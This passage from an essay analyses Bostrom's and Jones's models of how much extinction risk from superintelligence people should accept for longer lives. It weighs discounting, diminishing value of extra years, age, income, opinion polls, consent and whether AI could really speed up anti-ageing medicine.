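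The people and risks in VSL studies also differ from those that matter for AI. Krupnick (2001), in *How Much Will People Pay for Longevity*, notes that existing methods tend to focus on adults in the prime of life and on immediate changes in risk. Most people who benefit from environmental programmes are older, and many may have chronic heart or lung disease. Life extension has the same problem because most of its benefits would come decades from now, when today's healthy adults are old.

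The value people place on a lower risk of death depends on both the size and the timing of the reduction, even when the gain in life expectancy is the same. Hammitt and Tunçel (2023), in *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy*, asked people to compare three ways of gaining the same life expectancy: a lower risk of death over the next decade, a reduction by a fixed amount in every future year, and a reduction by a fixed percentage in every future year. They also asked what people would pay for gains of different sizes at different times. Because value varies in this way, we can't multiply a single price per year of life by 1,360 extra years. Bostrom's superintelligence is an extreme case of the percentage reduction, since it permanently cuts the death rate by about 97%.

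### What impatience does

Bostrom's appendices use impatience rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5% a year. With the formula he shares with Jones and his constant death rate of 2.5%, these rates lower the now-or-never cutoff from 97% to 61%, 44% and 32%, respectively. The woman's cutoff at 3% was 37% instead of 44% because her death rate starts low and rises, so fewer of her remaining years lie far in the future.

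At a 3% annual discount rate in Bostrom's model, 40 remaining years are worth about 18 years at full weight, and 1,400 are worth about 33. The cutoff is 36% for someone who could expect 200 years, 44% for someone who could expect 1,400, and 45% for someone who would never die. So for a person this impatient, it matters fairly little whether superintelligence offers 200 years or 1,400.

A discount rate of 3% a year is ordinary in plans that cover a few decades, but it looks strange over centuries. Someone who applied it consistently would give up a healthy year 200 years from now for an extra day today. A year of life a thousand years away would be worth about three millionths of a second now.

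That might be a reason to reject the 3% rate for very long lives. But a person could also care little about someone living a thousand years from now who shares almost none of her memories or plans, even if that person is herself. We can't infer which attitude she would have from her behaviour today, because nothing she can buy delivers benefits that far ahead.

Discount rates measured over short periods are a poor guide to rates over longer ones. Bostrom's example of a swimmer who hesitates at the edge of cold water would imply a discount rate of around 50% a minute. If people discount long delays less steeply than short ones, the right rate for centuries could be well below the rate for decades.

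Impatience also makes waiting to launch more attractive if AI only lengthens life. Suppose launching now carries a 50% risk of death, and that risk falls by 1% a year. In Bostrom's model, it is then best to launch at once if people aren't impatient, but to wait 29 years if they discount the future at 3% a year. The extra years come at the end of life, so an impatient person loses little by postponing them, but she still gives nearly full weight to the risk of dying at launch.

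If AI makes life better as well as longer, impatience can instead favor an earlier launch, because the better years start soon afterward and an impatient person doesn't want to wait for them. The table gives the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Impatience | Life after AI equally good | Life after AI twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
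| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

Bostrom says only that the improvement in life has to be "sufficiently large" for impatience to favour speed. In his model, the proportional improvement has to exceed

(m0 − m1)/r

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the danger a year, life after AI needs to be only 23% better. If it removes 1% a year, life has to be about 3.4 times as good, because the best delays are then so long that the added lifespan matters more.

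In these cases, impatience still lowers the highest risk a person would accept if the choice is to launch AI now or never. When life after AI is twice as good, a 3% discount rate reduces this cutoff from 98.6% to 72%. An impatient person can therefore reject a risk that a patient person would take, yet want to launch earlier when both are waiting for the risk to fall.

### When each extra year is worth less

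In Bostrom's simplest model, a life of 1,400 years is exactly 35 times as good as a life of 40. He doubts that most people see it that way. They would probably rather add ten years to a life of 30 than to a life of 1,390.

Curvature in life-years, k, measures how quickly extra years lose value as a life gets longer. In Bostrom's main version, L years of life are worth L^(1−k). If k is zero, every year counts the same. If k is 0.5, a life has to be four times as long to be twice as good. Without impatience, the cutoff is

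p* = 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−k)

which gives 93% for k = 0.26, 83% for k = 0.5 and 30% for k = 0.9. This treats both lifespans as certain, but the cutoffs would be the same if people died at random at a constant rate and averaged 40 or 1,400 years. (If k were 1 or more, immediate death would be infinitely bad and no risk would be acceptable, which can't describe anyone who crosses a road.)

Bostrom applies curvature to years that he has already discounted for impatience. Together the two lower the cutoff much further:

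| Impatience | k = 0 | k = 0.26 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 93% | 83% | 30% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 50% | 37% | 9% |
| 3% | 44% | 35% | 25% | 6% |
| 5% | 32% | 25% | 18% | 4% |

Bostrom's middle values, 3% and 0.26, give a tolerable risk of 35% if life after AI is no better than life now. That is close to Jones's results for a halved death rate and far below 97%.

A curvature of 0.26 changes the timing less. With 3% impatience and life twice as good after AI, it lengthens the best delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If the risk starts at 20% instead, the best delay rises from zero to about 13 months.

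### One coin flip, two explanations

As evidence that people don't treat all years of life alike, Bostrom describes a coin flip that would either double a person's remaining life or kill them immediately. He thinks people might refuse it even if the winner also got $10,000 or one more year of life.

If someone with 40 years left refuses the coin flip, even with the bonus year, we can conclude only that her k is above about 0.02. With a k of 0.26, she would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining years. Many people who find the coin flip appalling would probably refuse this gamble too.

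A more useful test is to ask for the largest risk she would accept for the doubling. Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes just over five doublings, so under the power function we can work out her cutoff from her answer:

| Largest risk she would accept to double her remaining years | Implied k | Implied cutoff for 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.26 | 93% |
| 25% | 0.58 | 77% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 42% |
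| 5% | 0.93 | 23% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 5% |

But this works only if curvature is the reason for her answer. Suppose she would accept at most a 23% risk to turn 40 certain years into 80. Curvature of about 0.62 would explain that, and so would impatience of 3% a year with no curvature. She should then accept up to a 74% risk for 1,400 years if the reason is curvature, but only 30% if it is impatience.

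The two explanations diverge because only impatience puts a ceiling on the value of a life. At 3% a year, no life can be worth more than 33 years at full weight, and 80 years already provide most of that. Under the power function, each doubling of a life's length raises its value by the same proportion, however long the life already is. Jones's results for wealth depend on the same kind of difference, since people should accept far more risk if the value of consumption has no ceiling. To choose between 30% and 74%, we would need to know how people value lives much longer than 80 years.

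### Where 0.26 comes from

Health economists estimate k because they need to compare treatments that add different numbers of years. Bostrom reports that they typically find the value of a life to be proportional to its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. He takes 0.74 as his middle value, which makes k equal to 0.26, and uses k values of 0.15 and 0.35 for lower and higher curvature. Without impatience, the cutoff stays between 90% and 95% across that range.

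One of the studies he cites, also available as a working paper, is *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models* by Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues, who surveyed nearly 1,300 people in Spain. In a method called a time trade-off, one group imagined living for ten years with a particular health problem and then dying, and said how many years in full health would be just as good. A second group compared different ways of spending a single year, each followed by nine years in full health.

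The researchers then used the first group's answers to predict the second group's. When they assumed that all years counted equally, their predictions differed significantly from the real answers for 34 of 41 health problems. With a power of 0.65, which means a k of 0.35, the predictions differed significantly for only nine. The researchers also list earlier estimates of the power, which range from 0.74 to 1.03. Bostrom's middle value matches the most curved of these, 0.74, and is less curved than the new estimate of 0.65.

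The longest life in the study lasted ten years, and Bostrom applies the result to lives 140 times as long. The second group also compared options that differed only in their first year, and the researchers suggested repeating the test over longer periods. The result may be a good estimate of how people compare months of good and bad health in the near future, but it is weak evidence of how they would value years of life centuries from now.

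The researchers also tried an exponential function, which does have a ceiling, and found it only slightly better than counting all years equally. This supports Bostrom's choice of a power function as his main version. But the questions covered only ten years, and a ceiling that people reach after 100 or 200 years would hardly show up over such a short period.

Adding a 3% discount rate may also count impatience twice. According to the Spanish study, the curvature reflects impatience and the falling value of extra years rather than dislike of risk, since the questions involved no gambles. The study adds that the two are hard to separate, because the later years of a life are also the furthest away. If the 0.26 already includes some impatience, adding the discount rate makes people look more cautious than they are, and the true cutoff for Bostrom's middle values could be well above 35%.

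Other studies mostly confirm that extra years lose value, but they don't cover very long lives. In *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, 5,367 people chose online between longer lives with health problems and shorter lives without them. A power function fit the results better than a straight line. *QALYs without bias* measures curvature separately for gains and losses of life, without assuming a particular function. The distinction between gains and losses could matter a lot for AI, since people may regard their next 40 years as already theirs and the centuries after that as a bonus. If losing what they have hurts more than an equal gain helps, a single value of k will overstate the risk they would accept.

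Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, come closer to testing whether the pattern changes with length. They asked members of the British public to rate three levels of arthritis, once as lasting ten years and once as lasting for as long as they expected to live. Scores tended to be lower over the longer period, which means people would give up a larger share of a long life to avoid the illness. Under the power function, the share should be the same at any length. The result suggests that distant years lose value faster than the power function allows, which would favour a ceiling. But only 101 people took part in the main phase, and none considered a life longer than they already expected to live.

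The standard time trade-off method is not designed for very long lives. According to *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference*, a 2025 study of time trade-offs, the usual protocol uses a period of ten years, extended to 20 only when someone considers an illness worse than death. Researchers could easily ask about 200 healthy years, but the answers would be hypothetical in a way that answers about arthritis are not.

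### Do people want centuries?

Many people say they don't want even a modest extension of their lives. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults said they would not want medical treatment that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, and 38% said they would. Taken at face value, this result means that most of the people whose preferences are supposed to justify the AI risk would decline the longer life it might bring.

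I don't think we should take the survey quite at face value. It is hard to imagine being 120 without being very frail, whereas Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would restore youthful health. People might also change their minds once their friends were having the treatment. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that everybody wants to live 1,400 years just because they don't want to die this year.

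Some people think a life can be complete. Bostrom discusses a view he calls the "full cup", which holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer is not significantly better. He distinguishes this from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which is mainly about giving everyone a fair share of years. If 500 years became a normal lifespan, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years too, but on the full cup view, living much past 70 would still not be significantly better.

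On the full-cup view, successful AI is worth much less, because most of the years it adds come after 70. Launching early also becomes worse for the young, who could lose years that do count. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would then be significantly later. The hope of a better life could still justify a large risk. If AI made every year before 70 twice as good and later years counted for nothing, someone who would otherwise live to exactly 70 would have a cutoff of 50%.

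Bostrom replies that the view probably confuses old age with what usually comes with it, such as pain, loneliness, lost independence and little to look forward to. He sees no reason why years should stop being valuable at 70 if medicine removed those things. He also cites a 1998 study by Joel Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health during the rest of it. Relatives and others who answered for the patients underestimated this reluctance. The patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

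The study is good evidence that life after 80 still matters to the people living it, even in poor health. It makes the strict full-cup view hard to believe, because that view implies those patients had almost nothing left to lose. But they were choosing between months within a single year, and someone of 85 can badly want to live another month without wanting another thousand years. Also, the patients interviewed a year later were those who had survived, and they may have been healthier or keener to live from the start.

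A looser version, in which later years count a little, doesn't support much caution either. Suppose a 30-year-old would live another 40 years without AI and another 1,400 with it, and she gives each year after age 70 1% of the weight of an earlier year. The 1,360 extra years are then worth 13.6 ordinary years, and her cutoff is 25%. The cutoff is 77% if the weight is 10%, and it falls to 3% only if the weight is 0.1%.

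So someone who thinks a long life eventually becomes complete needs to say that extra years lose value as they accumulate, not just that each one counts for less. That view is also more believable, since a healthy 75-year-old might have many things left to do and a healthy 600-year-old might have fewer. If the years after 70, no matter how many, could never add up to more than 20 ordinary ones, the 30-year-old's cutoff would be 33%. She wouldn't care whether AI offered a thousand years or a million, provided they were enough to reach that limit.

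## Which people alive today, and what they say they want

An 80-year-old facing the same gamble as the 30-year-old would have much less to lose. If the yearly death rate is about 0.08% at age 30 and doubles about every eight years, roughly as in rich countries, a 30-year-old has about 49 years left and an 80-year-old about nine. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which each person should prefer launching AI now to never having it, if success would bring 1,400 more years of life.

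| Person | Years left without AI | Cutoff with no impatience | Cutoff with 3% impatience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 5-year-old | 73 | 94.8% | 10% |
| Healthy 30-year-old | 49 | 96.5% | 24% |
| 80-year-old | 9 | 99.3% | 76% |
| 30-year-old whose illness leaves her five years | 5 | 99.6% | 86% |

If people don't discount the future, everyone should accept an enormous risk from AI, and age makes little difference to how much. But at a 3% discount rate, a healthy 30-year-old should refuse a 50% risk that an 80-year-old should gladly take.

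A planner who adds up the two people's years should accept any risk up to 50%, a limit that suits neither of them. At full weight, the 30-year-old's life is worth 24.9 years without AI and the 80-year-old's is worth 7.7, for a total of 32.6. With AI, each life is worth 32.6 years if it goes well. At a 50% risk, each can therefore expect 16.3 years, which leaves the total unchanged but doubles the 80-year-old's prospects and takes away more than a third of the 30-year-old's.

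The disagreement over timing is even sharper. Suppose the risk is 20% today and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The 80-year-old should want to launch immediately. The 30-year-old should want to wait about 20 years, until the risk is around 2.5%. By then, about 19 in 20 of today's 80-year-olds would be dead. The 30-year-old's answer would be almost the same if she weren't impatient. If life after AI were twice as good, she should wait only about five years.

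These gaps depend on AI reversing ageing. If it only halved death rates while people kept growing older, the effect would be like making everyone eight years younger. The 30-year-old would gain about eight years of life and the 80-year-old between four and five. If neither were impatient, their cutoffs would be 14% and 33%, well below the 50% that Jones's constant death rate implies.

### Rich and poor

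The tolerable risk also depends on income. Suppose AI brought unlimited wealth but no extra years of life, and living standards would stay the same without it. With γ = 2 in Jones's utility function, someone who consumes the American average of $40,000 a year should accept a 14% risk. The figure is 29% for someone who consumes $20,000, 7% for someone who consumes $80,000 and 1.4% for someone who consumes $400,000.

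It is believable that poorer people would accept more risk, since they have more to gain from wealth. But the formula gives implausible results for much of the world. It gives life a negative score below about $5,700 a year, which implies that death would be an improvement and no risk would be too high. Billions of people live on less than that, and they plainly don't see their lives that way. Jones fitted the function to Americans, so we can't use it to work out how much risk a farmer in Malawi should accept. It also assumes that the new wealth would reach her.

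Income makes less difference to how much risk is tolerable if AI lengthens lives. Assuming constant death rates, as Bostrom does, someone who has 40 years left, discounts the future at 3% and could live 1,400 years with AI would tolerate a risk of up to 60% if they consume half as much as the average American, and up to 45% if they consume ten times the average. A billionaire who wants to launch AI soon can't easily justify it by his own need for money. Bostrom notes that some people may have private reasons to hurry, such as glory, profit or influence.

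### Priority to the worse off

Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The worse off have less to lose and more to gain, and those who are old or sick may die before the risk falls. He also considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. A planner who holds this view should therefore launch sooner than one who counts everyone's gains equally.

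Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, and so less reason to wait, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years among people now alive is much smaller because of that difference in age.

The argument also depends on who counts as worse off. If it is people with few years left, the old get priority, which favours speed. If it is people who have lived only a few years so far, the young get priority, which favours waiting. Bostrom rejects this second measure with an example. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he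 has lived less.

Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare the total length of people's lives. He suggests that in rich countries, people now about 80 may have the shortest total lives, because younger people can expect decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most 80-year-olds will. This measure would again favour speed in rich countries, but the answer is less clear in poor countries because of high infant mortality. The "full cup" view gives priority to the young and so favours waiting.

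All these measures rank people by how they would fare without AI. But a failed launch would make the children who die in it very badly off too. Suppose a planner values each life by the logarithm of its total length, so that a year counts for more in a short life. With no impatience, the cutoff would still be 96% for the 80-year-old, but fall to 75% for the 30-year-old and 51% for the 5-year-old. Priority to the worse off can therefore be a reason for caution if we judge people by how their lives turn out. Philosophers disagree about whether to do that or to judge people by their prospects beforehand, as Bostrom's argument requires.

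### Family, strangers and humanity

In the calculations so far, everyone cares only about themselves. Bostrom expects that including the concern old and young people have for each other would make little difference, because the two concerns roughly cancel out.

The arithmetic for a single family supports Bostrom. Suppose the 30-year-old is the 80-year-old's granddaughter, and each counts the other's life half as much as their own. With 3% impatience, her cutoff rises from 24% to 41% and his falls from 76% to 59%. The average stays at 50%, so caring about each other brings their cutoffs closer together without changing the planner's answer. Bostrom doesn't think friendship clearly shifts the answer either, because the very old have outlived many of their friends and the very young haven't met many people yet.

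He does find one small effect that favours waiting. A planner who gives extra weight to the wishes of the old because they are worse off also gives extra weight to the people they love, who are mostly younger.

Bostrom's point about families doesn't apply to a wish for humanity to survive, since people who don't exist yet can't want an earlier launch themselves. It is unclear how strong that wish is. One participant in the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper argued that almost every measure suggests it is weak, since birth rates are falling and governments keep putting cheap fuel ahead of the climate. But the birth rate is poor evidence, because someone can choose to have no children and still be horrified at the thought of nobody having any.

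In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether people find extinction uniquely bad. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. People counted as finding extinction uniquely bad if they said the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second. Only 23% did so in the basic version, but 50% did when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

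We can put this question in the life-years used earlier, where F is the value of humanity's survival for each living person. If people have 40 years left on average, killing 80% of them takes away 32 years per person. Killing the rest takes away another eight years plus F, assuming the survivors would have recovered. Someone whose F is above 24 should therefore find extinction uniquely bad.

But an F of 24 lowers Bostrom's 97% cutoff only to about 96%. Halving the cutoff takes an F of around 1,400, and the question can't distinguish people whose F is 25 from people whose F is 25,000. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would give up centuries of life to protect the long-term future, though it is good evidence that many don't think about that future unless someone prompts them.

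### What people tell pollsters

An Australian survey of 933 people came closest to asking the public about the gamble in the models. Half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years, according to *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

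The models imply that people should tolerate far more risk than that. In Bostrom's simplest model, someone with 40 years left should accept up to a 33% risk in exchange for 20 extra years. If future years are discounted at 3% a year, the limit falls to 15%, before counting any benefit to the climate. The people who refused may also have been turning down a milder danger than the one in the models, since a catastrophe need not kill everyone.

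Someone could refuse a 1% risk because extra years are worth almost nothing to her. If she isn't impatient, her curvature in life-years would have to be at least 0.975, far above the 0.26 in Bostrom's main version. She could also refuse because she cares about humanity's survival, but her F would have to be at least 1,940, which is enough to lower the cutoff for 1,400 years of life from 97% to about 41%. Or she might refuse because she doesn't believe the offer.

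Support for the ten-year delay is less surprising. If AI is ready now, the catastrophe would kill everyone, and success would give people 1,400 years of life, anyone younger than their late forties should still prefer to wait ten years for that cut in risk, whether or not they are impatient. Older people should want to launch at once. The 80% who support the delay must therefore include many people who, according to the models, should prefer an immediate launch.

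Support for a 50-year delay is much harder to explain by self-interest. Nearly half of today's 30-year-olds would die before the delay ended, along with almost everyone now over 60. Supporters presumably care about those who come after them, or don't expect AI to lengthen their own lives.

American pollsters have mostly asked vaguer questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults AP-NORC interviewed in September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8% too slowly. That month, Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose among four options for what American AI companies should do (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise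 found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

Support for a halt looks larger when the question is about a halt alone. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, reports in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that just under two-thirds of 2,000 American adults surveyed supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. That is about twice the share who chose to stop in the Quinnipiac poll. People who would prefer a slowdown may still support a pause if a slowdown isn't an option.

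Polls on superintelligence show the same sensitivity. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligence. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports a poll that found 68% support for a bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But most of the 1,007 likely voters the AI Policy Institute surveyed for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) preferred measures to make deployment safe over either an outright ban or leaving companies alone.

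People outside the United States and Australia are often more hopeful. In most of the 30-plus countries covered by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), majorities say AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Southeast Asians are the most optimistic, and North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. In Australia, 64% think the risks are greater, up 12 points since 2024, according to Lowy Institute's *Artificial intelligence majority say risks outweigh benefits*.

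This only loosely fits the prediction that poorer people should be more willing to take the gamble. Southeast Asians also have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, which could explain their optimism equally well. Thinking that AI has more benefits than drawbacks also doesn't imply accepting a 20% chance of extinction.

The models also predict that older people should be in more of a hurry, and Americans fit this pattern. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that people under 30 in the AP-NORC poll were more worried about the speed of AI than people aged 60 or older. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts* finds that Americans aged 18 to 24 are more likely to call AI a risk. But in Australia older people are more sceptical, according to Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians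 believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025). Older people have fewer years left in both countries, so that alone can't explain both patterns. Young Americans may be worried about getting their first job.

### Values or odds

Two people who want the same things can give a pollster opposite answers because they disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone. The woman with 40 years left, whose cutoff was 37%, should prefer launching AI to never having it if she thinks the chance is 5%. With the same values, she should want a ban if she thinks the chance is 60%.

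Many people do think the danger is large. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters surveyed in mid-2026 said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. In an October 2025 Roy Morgan survey of 3,543 Australians, 25% saw a risk of extinction from AI within 20 years. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

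Beliefs about the benefits matter as much. If the same woman thought there was only a 10% chance that successful AI would lengthen her life, her cutoff would fall from 37% to between 5% and 6%. If she told a pollster that AI is moving too fast, we couldn't tell from that answer whether she fears dying in a catastrophe, doubts the medical benefits or worries about her job.

The Australian survey is better evidence about values because it stated both the risk and the reward. But respondents may not have believed the numbers. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and someone who is told "1%" by a source they distrust may answer as if the figure were 10%. Bostrom adds that people may misunderstand their own interests or adjust their answers to sound respectable.

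People may also hold these beliefs only loosely. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's survey named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. Some may have meant extinction in the distant future. Others may feel powerless, like the Minnesota truck driver who brought up the *Terminator* films with the Associated Press and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

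Pollsters could separate values from beliefs by asking each person how large she thinks the risk is, what she expects to gain, and the largest risk she would accept for that gain. Until they do, the polls are decent evidence that the public wants more caution than the models imply is best, but the reasons remain mostly unclear. Still, the support for a 50-year delay suggests that many people either want something besides longer lives for themselves or don't expect AI to lengthen their lives.

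### Accepting a risk for someone else

Even if pollsters did ask and got honest, well-informed answers, people would still disagree. Nobody can launch superintelligence only for those who want it.

A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute proposes prohibiting superintelligence until it has "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute argues that superintelligence sorely lacks that support. The condition does not specify how strong the support must be or which public must give it. Americans and Australians, who answered most of these polls, make up fewer than one in 20 of the people who would bear the risk.

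Häggström's minimum, a solid majority of the world's population, at least includes everyone else. But a majority can still gamble with the lives of a minority who have more to lose. The world's median age is a little over 30, so if everyone faced rich-country death rates and had 3% impatience, about half of humanity would gain from a launch with a 25% risk and half would lose. More than a quarter of the people alive are children, who can't vote and have the lowest cutoffs in the table.

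Economists sometimes approve a policy if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. A launch at high risk fails that test. If the planner launched at a 50% risk, no amount of money could make up for the 30-year-old's loss. The winners could compensate her only if the launch succeeded, and with Jones's utility function and γ = 2, even infinite wealth would raise her cutoff only from 24% to about 34%.

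The 80-year-old can object that her refusal also harms him, because he will die while she waits. He is right, so giving everyone a veto isn't neutral. But by ordinary moral standards, exposing someone to a deadly danger is worse than failing to give someone else a treatment. A hospital isn't allowed to force one patient into a dangerous trial, even if ten others are desperate for the drug. Governments impose risks on people who object, as when they let aircraft fly over houses, but those risks are tiny by comparison.

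A stricter rule would allow a launch only if every person alive could expect to gain from it, so the limit would be the lowest cutoff in the population rather than the average. With 3% impatience and 1,400 years on offer, that limit is about 10%, the figure for a healthy young child, which is still ten times the risk that half of the Australians refused. If the danger is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, it would take a little over six years to reach 10%, and more than a third of today's 80-year-olds would die in the meantime.

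## How likely AI is to lengthen present lives, and whether that requires superintelligence

The young child's 10% limit, like most of the cutoffs so far, assumes that AI would certainly give people 1,400 years if it didn't kill them. No medicine has come close to that. AI would have to speed up medical research, the research would have to produce treatments that slow or reverse ageing itself, and the treatments would have to reach most people now alive before they died. There is some evidence that AI speeds up research and very little that anything slows human ageing, and the timing is mostly guesswork.

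Some critics of Bostrom accept this part of his argument. Häggström thinks the prospects for radical life extension look excellent if someone builds an aligned superintelligence.

### A small chance of a very long life

Let q be the probability that AI gives people 1,400 years if it doesn't kill them. If it fails to lengthen their lives, they have the same 40 years they would have had anyway. For someone who isn't impatient, the cutoff becomes

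p* = 1 − 40/(40 + 1,360q)

The last column of the table is for the woman from earlier, with her 3% impatience.

| Chance that successful AI brings 1,400 years | Cutoff with no impatience | Cutoff with 3% impatience |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 37% |
| 50% | 94% | 23% |
| 10% | 77% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.06% |

Without impatience, the extra 1,360 years are worth 34 times the 40 years she already expects. If q, her chance of getting them, is 1 in 34, that chance is worth as much as her whole remaining life and justifies a 50% risk of losing it. With 3% impatience, the extra years are worth only about 12 undiscounted years, and her cutoff falls almost in proportion to q. A patient person can therefore be very doubtful about anti-ageing medicine and still accept a large extinction risk, but an impatient person can't. Doubt also matters more if each added year of life is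 worth less than the one before. With Bostrom's middle value for this decline and no impatience, the cutoff is 56% if q is 10%, and 11% if q is 1%.

It also matters why someone doubts that AI will lengthen lives. Suppose she thinks there is only a 10% chance that AI will be powerful enough either to defeat ageing or to kill everyone. If it isn't that powerful, launching it changes nothing, so the other 90% shouldn't affect her choice. She should still launch if she thinks a powerful AI would have less than a 97% chance of killing everyone. Her doubt supports more caution only if she has reason to think an AI could be powerful enough to kill everyone yet fail to lengthen lives, perhaps because human biology doesn't allow it or the treatments would come too late.

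### A century of medicine in a decade

The best-known optimistic case comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He guessed that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

Amodei reasons that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these are new tools for measuring or altering living things. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters a lot. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Amodei thinks that huge numbers of AI "virtual biologists" could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts that they could fit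 a century of progress into one year, because experiments on cells and animals take time however clever the experimenter is.

He expected this to double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Life expectancy had nearly doubled in the 20th century, some drugs make rats live 25% to 50% longer, and some turtles live for 200 years. Living to 150 might give people enough time for medicine to add years to their lives faster than those years pass, which he called "escape velocity". He said there was no guarantee that this is biologically possible.

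The 20th-century trend is weak support for a second doubling. Much of the first doubling came from preventing deaths in childhood, as Amodei acknowledges, and a country can do that only once. A 2024 study by the demographer Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that average life expectancy in the countries where people live longest rose between 1990 and 2019, but maximum lifespan did not, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). The study estimated that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can slow ageing considerably, according to the German magazine sportärztezeitung.

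That exception means Olshansky's work doesn't refute Amodei, who expects AI to slow ageing. Olshansky told TIME that much longer lives would require entirely new ways of altering the biology of ageing. His findings even support Bostrom's assumption that people have only about 40 years left without a breakthrough.

Curing diseases one by one would lengthen lives much less than slowing ageing. If AI cut the risk of death by 90% at every age but people kept ageing, a 30-year-old in a rich country would gain about 26 years. Her cutoff for tolerable AI risk would then be about 35%, if she valued later years as much as earlier ones.

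A gain much smaller than 1,400 years could still justify a large risk. If AI raised someone's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 120, roughly what Amodei's 150-year lifespan would give a 30-year-old, the cutoff would be 67% without impatience. An impatient person's cutoff would still be about 36%. She cares little about the later centuries, so she doesn't need to believe in escape velocity to accept a large risk.

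So far, laboratories use AI for more ordinary work. Fortune (2026) reports that scientists at elite institutes are using AI agents to analyse and label data and coordinate research, tasks that can make a project take years. This supports the claim that AI speeds up research, but these uses fall far short of a tenfold increase in major discoveries.

### The speed of a trial

A new drug spends much of its development time in tests on people. OpenAI puts the median length of clinical development at 8.3 years and the whole path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years. It also reports that trials have become longer and that only 7.9% of drugs that enter the first phase of testing are approved.

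Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that AI might design drugs that are more likely to work without shortening the time it takes to test them. AI also needs rich data from people to learn which drugs will work, and much of that data comes from early trials. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* adds that biology may not yet have enough high-quality data for even a superintelligence to use its full ability. The biotechnology founder Martin Borch Jensen similarly told Transformer that AI will be held back wherever researchers can't produce data on a large scale.

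Amodei replied that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The Covid-19 vaccines worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months.

The statistics support him. Suppose a drug cut the death rate of 70-year-olds by 15%. At the rich-country death rates used earlier, a trial would need about 10,000 people and between four and five years to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the drug halved the death rate, 1,000 people and about three years would be enough. So a trial of a powerful anti-ageing drug wouldn't have to last decades, though it couldn't show that the drug would keep working for centuries.

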